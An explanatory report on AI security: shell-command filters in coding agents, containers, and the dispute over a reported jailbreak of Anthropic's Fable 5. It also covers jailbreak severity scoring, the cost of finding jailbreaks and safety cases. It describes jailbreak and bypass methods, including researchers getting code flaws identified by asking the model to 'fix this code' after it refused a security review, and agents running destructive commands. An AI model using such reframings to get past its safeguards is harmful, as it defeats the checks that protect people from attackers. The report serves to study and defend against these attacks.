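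The eleventh agent, Continue, has a filter that works out more of what the shell will do and prompts the user when the result is uncertain. None of 24 attacks ran without permission in its default mode, but 18 ran or would have run in the command-line version with automatic approval on. SC Media wrote that Continue blocked all the tested bypasses, which is true only of the default mode. Adversa AI also lists remaining gaps in the filter itself.

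Refusing what a checker can't interpret is a much sounder rule than listing what is dangerous. *ParseGap* (2026) tested a stricter checker, ShellPlan, which supports only part of the shell's language and escalates commands that use the rest. In 250 runs, no attack succeeded against ShellPlan, while 146 succeeded with no filter and 138 with the filter from Roo Code, one of the agents in the GuardFall survey. With ShellPlan, agents based on the six strongest models still completed all 36 standard programming tasks, but only 20 of 24 tasks that required unsupported features.

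Even a checker that interprets every command correctly can't determine whether a command should be run. An ordinary command to run a project's tests also runs whatever code the project's author put in them. A container works better here because it limits the damage without judging the command. In one of Adversa AI's tests, an agent ran a command to delete everything and destroyed only the disposable container.

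### Which flaws developers can close

Developers can fully patch a flaw, in the sense used for software, if the harm requires an action that passes through ordinary software and someone can state in advance when that action is allowed.

| Flaw | What closes it | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text makes the agent use a tool the task doesn't need. | A plan fixed before the agent reads the text | Tasks whose steps depend on the text |
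| Private data goes to an unapproved address. | Labels and a policy on every route out | Sending to new recipients without approval |
| One document changes how the agent treats another. | A separate model for each document, with answers in a fixed form | Free-form comparisons |
| A command damages the user's computer. | A container with no access to the user's files or accounts | Direct work on those files and accounts |

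The policy has to cover every route out of the system. In EchoLeak, the data left when a browser loaded an image in Copilot's answer. A fixed plan to search, summarize and display the answer would not have stopped that, because displaying the answer was part of the plan. The designers would also have had to treat loading the image as sending data and apply the policy there.

None of these controls stops an attacker from putting false information in a summary or persuading a user to approve the wrong thing. But when the false information would lead to a specific action, developers can often restrict that action. An agent that can pay only the bank accounts already on file can't send a supplier's money to an attacker's new account, however convincing the email. An employee then has to check and enter every genuine change to a supplier's bank details.

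## What can be claimed about the safety of a deployed model

An employee can check a change of bank details before an agent pays a supplier. Nobody can add a similar check when the answer itself is harmful, as when a chatbot explains how to break into a network. Developers rely mainly on training and classifiers to prevent such answers, so any claim they make about the model's safety depends on defenses that sometimes fail. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline worldwide for almost three weeks in June 2026 because of a dispute over one reported failure.

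### What Anthropic claimed at the launch

Anthropic released the model in two versions on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers for subjects such as hacking and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of early sessions ran without switching to the older model.

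Anthropic later described four groups of requests that the hacking classifiers are trained to tell apart:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of a security professional's job but look the same when a criminal does them.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find.
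- Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws.

The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups. They also block a large part of the third and a little of the fourth, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Honest users also get refusals because of this margin, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

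Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concluded that breaking the hacking safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". According to SC Media, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak for single questions about discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days they had extended it to some multi-step agent work, but they never completed a long attack. The institute warned that these figures don't measure how robust the safeguards are, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods.

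The two results are compatible, since Anthropic didn't count the institute's jailbreak as universal. But someone who knew only about the bounty could easily think skilled testers had made no progress. A hacker also announced a jailbreak soon after the launch, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real one.

### The report that took Fable 5 offline

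Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury Secretary about jailbreaks on June 11. The next day, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

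Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and coauthored the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, read the research paper at Anthropic's request. She said she was not being paid for this, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

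Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the results as a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. In a fuller account on June 30, Anthropic added that the model had once written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

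Officials described a far more serious workaround. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Moussouris's reading of the paper supports Anthropic's version, but she read only one report and Anthropic chose her to read it, so her account can't rule out worse findings by the other companies.

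Moussouris also denied that the behavior was a jailbreak. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the repairs every day, and she argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defense. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts, including Moussouris, signed an open letter against the controls.

Her argument is convincing about the harm but less so about the classifier. Fable 5 refused to look for flaws but repaired them when the researchers asked, and anyone can work out from a repair what was wrong, so the refusal protected very little. A consistent policy would either block both requests or allow both, and Anthropic later tried something close to each.

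### What "fixed" meant

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announces a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

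The 99% figure supports the claim of an instance fix, but it supports the claim of a rate fix only against someone who keeps using the reported technique. Anthropic didn't give the number of trials or report tests by people who knew about the new classifier and tried to get around it. A request that rarely works may still succeed if repeated often enough, but that matters little here if Anthropic is right that weaker models give the same help.

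It is harder to tell what the government meant by a fix. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (James, 2026) reports that Trump adviser David Sacks said Anthropic had "refused" to fix the problem. Sources close to the company denied this to Axios and Fox Business. On June 26, the Commerce Department cited "significant progress" and allowed the release of Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. None of these accounts mentions a test that the repaired model had to pass.

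The dispute was also about trust. Weeks earlier, officials had threatened export controls over access to Mythos by a foreign company they linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Axios noted that perfect jailbreak resistance might be impossible, and one source thought a change of attitude at Anthropic might settle the matter instead. The law firm Steptoe lists conditions for Fable 5's return that mostly concern conduct, such as coordinating future launches with the government and reporting malicious use. The end of the controls is therefore weak evidence about how well the new classifier works.

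Moussouris saw the change as a loss, complaining in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that Fable 5 now hands defensive tasks to a weaker model and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos.

In September, Anthropic moved partway toward her position. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 announced that all users could now search source code for vulnerabilities, although the classifiers would still block other risky requests. The model was no longer supposed to refuse most of what Amazon had reported in June. A vendor can close a jailbreak report by permitting the behavior, which is reasonable if the behavior was never very harmful. But this doesn't repair the classifier, and the vendor shouldn't count it as evidence that the classifier has become harder to evade.

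### Grading jailbreaks by severity

The number of working jailbreaks is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, because one that produces working attacks on power grids would be worse than 100 that produce rude poems. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 jailbreaks known to the security group 0DIN worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The fall suggests progress, but the suspension cut short the tests of Fable 5, so 11 is a minimum.

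After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
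|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same. | The output is as good as a domain expert's, or makes experts much faster. |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability. | It works on many targets or types of attack. |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries. | It works on the first or second try. |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work. | It is already public. |

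The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can't lower it, but they can raise it, for example if no quick repair exists or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public and no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious because attackers would have learned of a hole in a vast number of servers. A jailbreak that produces the same output today is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and attackers gain nothing from the output.

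A jailbreak can therefore become harmless without any repair. It can also become more severe even if the model stays the same, for instance when someone publishes it and its discoverability score rises. Severity can change over time, so a severity rating, like a catch rate, needs to be reported with a date.

The scale would have made the argument about Fable 5 easier to settle. By Anthropic's account, the reported technique provided no capability gain and was CJS-0. If it unlocked all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities, as officials reportedly believed, it would have scored high on both capability gain and breadth. Assessors could have resolved the question by giving weaker models the same tasks and comparing the results, as Anthropic says it did.

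The main weakness of the scale is its baseline. Anthropic compares the jailbroken model with tools already widely available, including other AI models. If a competitor releases a capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 might count as giving attackers nothing new. That rating would be accurate for the single jailbreak, but every developer could make the same argument by pointing to other developers' models, and the ratings would fall while the total danger rose. Developers also have an interest in low ratings for their own products, so outside assessors should do the scoring.

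### What a jailbreak costs to find

Safeguards can also be compared by how much work it takes to break them. The UK AI Security Institute records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government reported that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute still found a way to bypass every system it tested.

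The Decoder reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours and couldn't verify the final fix. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which draws on OpenAI's system card, reports that testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. These jailbreaks kept working through long agent tasks and didn't appear to make the model less capable, unlike some attacks on Anthropic's earlier classifiers. OpenAI blocked the attacks it received, but the institute expected testers to find more.

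These figures don't form a trend, because the institute tested different requests under different conditions. The type of request alone makes a large difference. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that developers have focused on some dangerous requests, and that others can take about 10 minutes to unlock. The time also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours.

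FAR.AI has since estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a program that automatically breaks known jailbreaks into parts and recombines them. Finding a jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested cost $58, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Finding a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

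The comparison between models is useful because all four faced the same attacks. But $14,000 is only a lower bound on the cost of one method, and another method could cost less. If an expert charges $200 an hour and needs six hours, a universal jailbreak costs $1,200. The institute's testers found some for GPT-5.6 within hours, though they worked on pre-launch versions that OpenAI then changed. FAR.AI says its figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

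The high cost of finding a jailbreak also protects less if people share what they find. If 1,000 users split a cost of $14,000, each pays $14. The protection also depends on how long a jailbreak keeps working after someone finds it. If a criminal can earn $1,000 a day from a jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find, they recover the cost in two weeks. A vendor that usually blocks new jailbreaks within two days makes this a bad investment, even if its classifier is no harder to break than a competitor's.

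### A claim that can expire

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A statistical defense can be part of such an argument if the vendor states exactly what the evidence covers. An invented vendor could make this claim about an assistant that should refuse to write exploits:

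> This claim covers version 3.1 of the assistant and its classifiers, as tested in November 2026. The vendor hired 60 experienced jailbreakers and told them how the classifiers work. Each worked separately for up to 40 hours to get a working exploit for any of ten unpublished flaws. None succeeded. With 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of attackers with similar skill, knowledge and time would succeed. A successful jailbreak would save a skilled attacker about two weeks of work on one flaw. Staff review suspicious accounts within four hours and block a confirmed method within two days. The claim lapses on March 1, 2027, or sooner if the vendor changes the model or classifiers, monitoring fails, or anyone demonstrates a jailbreak that the testers missed.

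This claim is sound if the vendor has evidence for the two weeks and the response times as well as for the test. It specifies the attacker, budget, rate and consequence, so an outsider can dispute each one. It doesn't imply that no jailbreak exists, or that a team with 1,000 hours would fail.

The same vendor could also write:

> The assistant is secure against jailbreaks. Experts attacked it for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and the vendor has patched the only bypass reported since.

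Both facts in the second sentence could be true, but they don't support the first sentence. Testers who found no universal jailbreak may have found many narrower ones. The 1,000 hours could come from ten people who each worked for weeks or from 1,000 people who gave up after an hour. "Patched" may mean only that the reported text no longer works. The claim also has no version or date, so no later event can make it expire.

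Anthropic did not make a claim this broad for Fable 5. It wrote at the launch, and again in June, that perfect resistance was probably impossible. But its claims still lacked several parts of a sound one. It did not specify an attacker or a budget for "extremely difficult", or state the number of trials behind the 99% figure. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. That statement does not rule out jailbreaks rated high on the draft scale.

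To use the sound claim in a safety case, the vendor has to estimate how much harm would remain:

expected harm = number of attackers × chance that each succeeds × harm per day × days until the vendor blocks the method

If 200 attackers like the testers try before March, the 5% limit allows for up to ten successes. The vendor then has to show that the harm from ten attackers, each with a working jailbreak for about two days, would be tolerable. If it can't, further testing is unlikely to help, because establishing a much lower limit would take thousands of testers. A more practical option would be to reduce the harm per success, for example by letting only verified professionals use the riskiest functions.

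The number of attackers is the least certain part of the formula. One of the ten could publish the method, and thousands of people might use it before the vendor responds. So a public jailbreak should void the claim immediately, even if the vendor expects to block it the same afternoon.

The benefits of releasing a model can also be temporary. OpenAI argued for broad access to GPT-5.6 partly because the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, but added that this opportunity for defenders may narrow as models get better at attacking. A safety case that relies on this balance between defense and attack has to be reviewed with every new model, even if the classifiers still work as well as before.

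### When a quick response is enough

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat security as continual response. Anthropic wants its own staff and partners to find major jailbreaks before criminals do. It keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days so that it can investigate, has set up a program for outsiders to report jailbreaks, and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary defenses against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

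David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, by contrast, advised that a language model may not suit a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The two positions are compatible in most cases. Continual response reduces the remaining risk, and a company can then decide whether that risk is low enough. They conflict when a vendor cites its response as a reason to use the model where even one failure would be intolerable.

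Responding to attacks after they succeed works well when each attack does limited damage, someone notices it soon, and the damage can be undone. Spam meets all three conditions. A shopping agent might too, if it has a spending limit and customers can cancel its orders. Jailbreaks of a hosted model are easier to notice quickly than prompt injections, because the company can look for misuse in its own records, while the victim of an injection may see nothing unusual.

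The formula above is misleading when the harm comes all at once. If an agent sends a company's customer records to an attacker, the loss is complete within seconds, and blocking the method two days later protects only other companies. The same is true of dangerous knowledge. If a jailbroken model had revealed Log4Shell in December 2021, the attacker would still have known about the flaw after the jailbreak was blocked the next day. Only the people who ran the affected servers could have limited the damage, by updating their software.

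For harm of this kind, the vendor has to make the case for safety before release, based on the chance that even one attack succeeds during the whole period of use. No vendor has shown that a learned defense can keep this chance close to zero against skilled attackers. The agency's advice is therefore the better guide, unless a control outside the model prevents the harmful action. In a hospital, for instance, a model could draft changes to patients' drug doses if a pharmacist has to approve each one, but it shouldn't be able to change the doses itself.

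### Models that nobody can recall

The suspension of Fable 5 was heavy-handed, and many defenders lost a useful tool. But it was possible because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. They could stop everyone from using it within hours of the government's order, and Anthropic could also add a classifier for every user at once.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can copy them and run the model privately. The developer can't suspend these copies, replace their classifiers or watch for misuse. Users can leave out any separate classifier, and they can fine-tune away much of the model's own training to refuse. Researchers did such fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 Turbo even without access to its weights.

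A safety case for open weights therefore can't use most of the sound claim above. Monitoring and response times don't apply, and an expiry date has no effect if people keep using the model after it passes. The developer has to assume that attackers will remove the safeguards, and has to show that the model would still give them little they couldn't get elsewhere. The developer also has to consider that better tools and cheap fine-tuning could later make the same weights more dangerous than they were at release.

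Moussouris pointed out that export controls can't reach the open-weight and foreign models that attackers use, and she expected many of them to match Fable and Mythos within months. If they do, restricting the same abilities in a hosted model would be less useful, and a jailbreak that unlocks them would drop to CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale, as the Log4Shell example did. Unlike Log4Shell, which defenders can remove from a server by updating the software, a published model can't be removed from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it.
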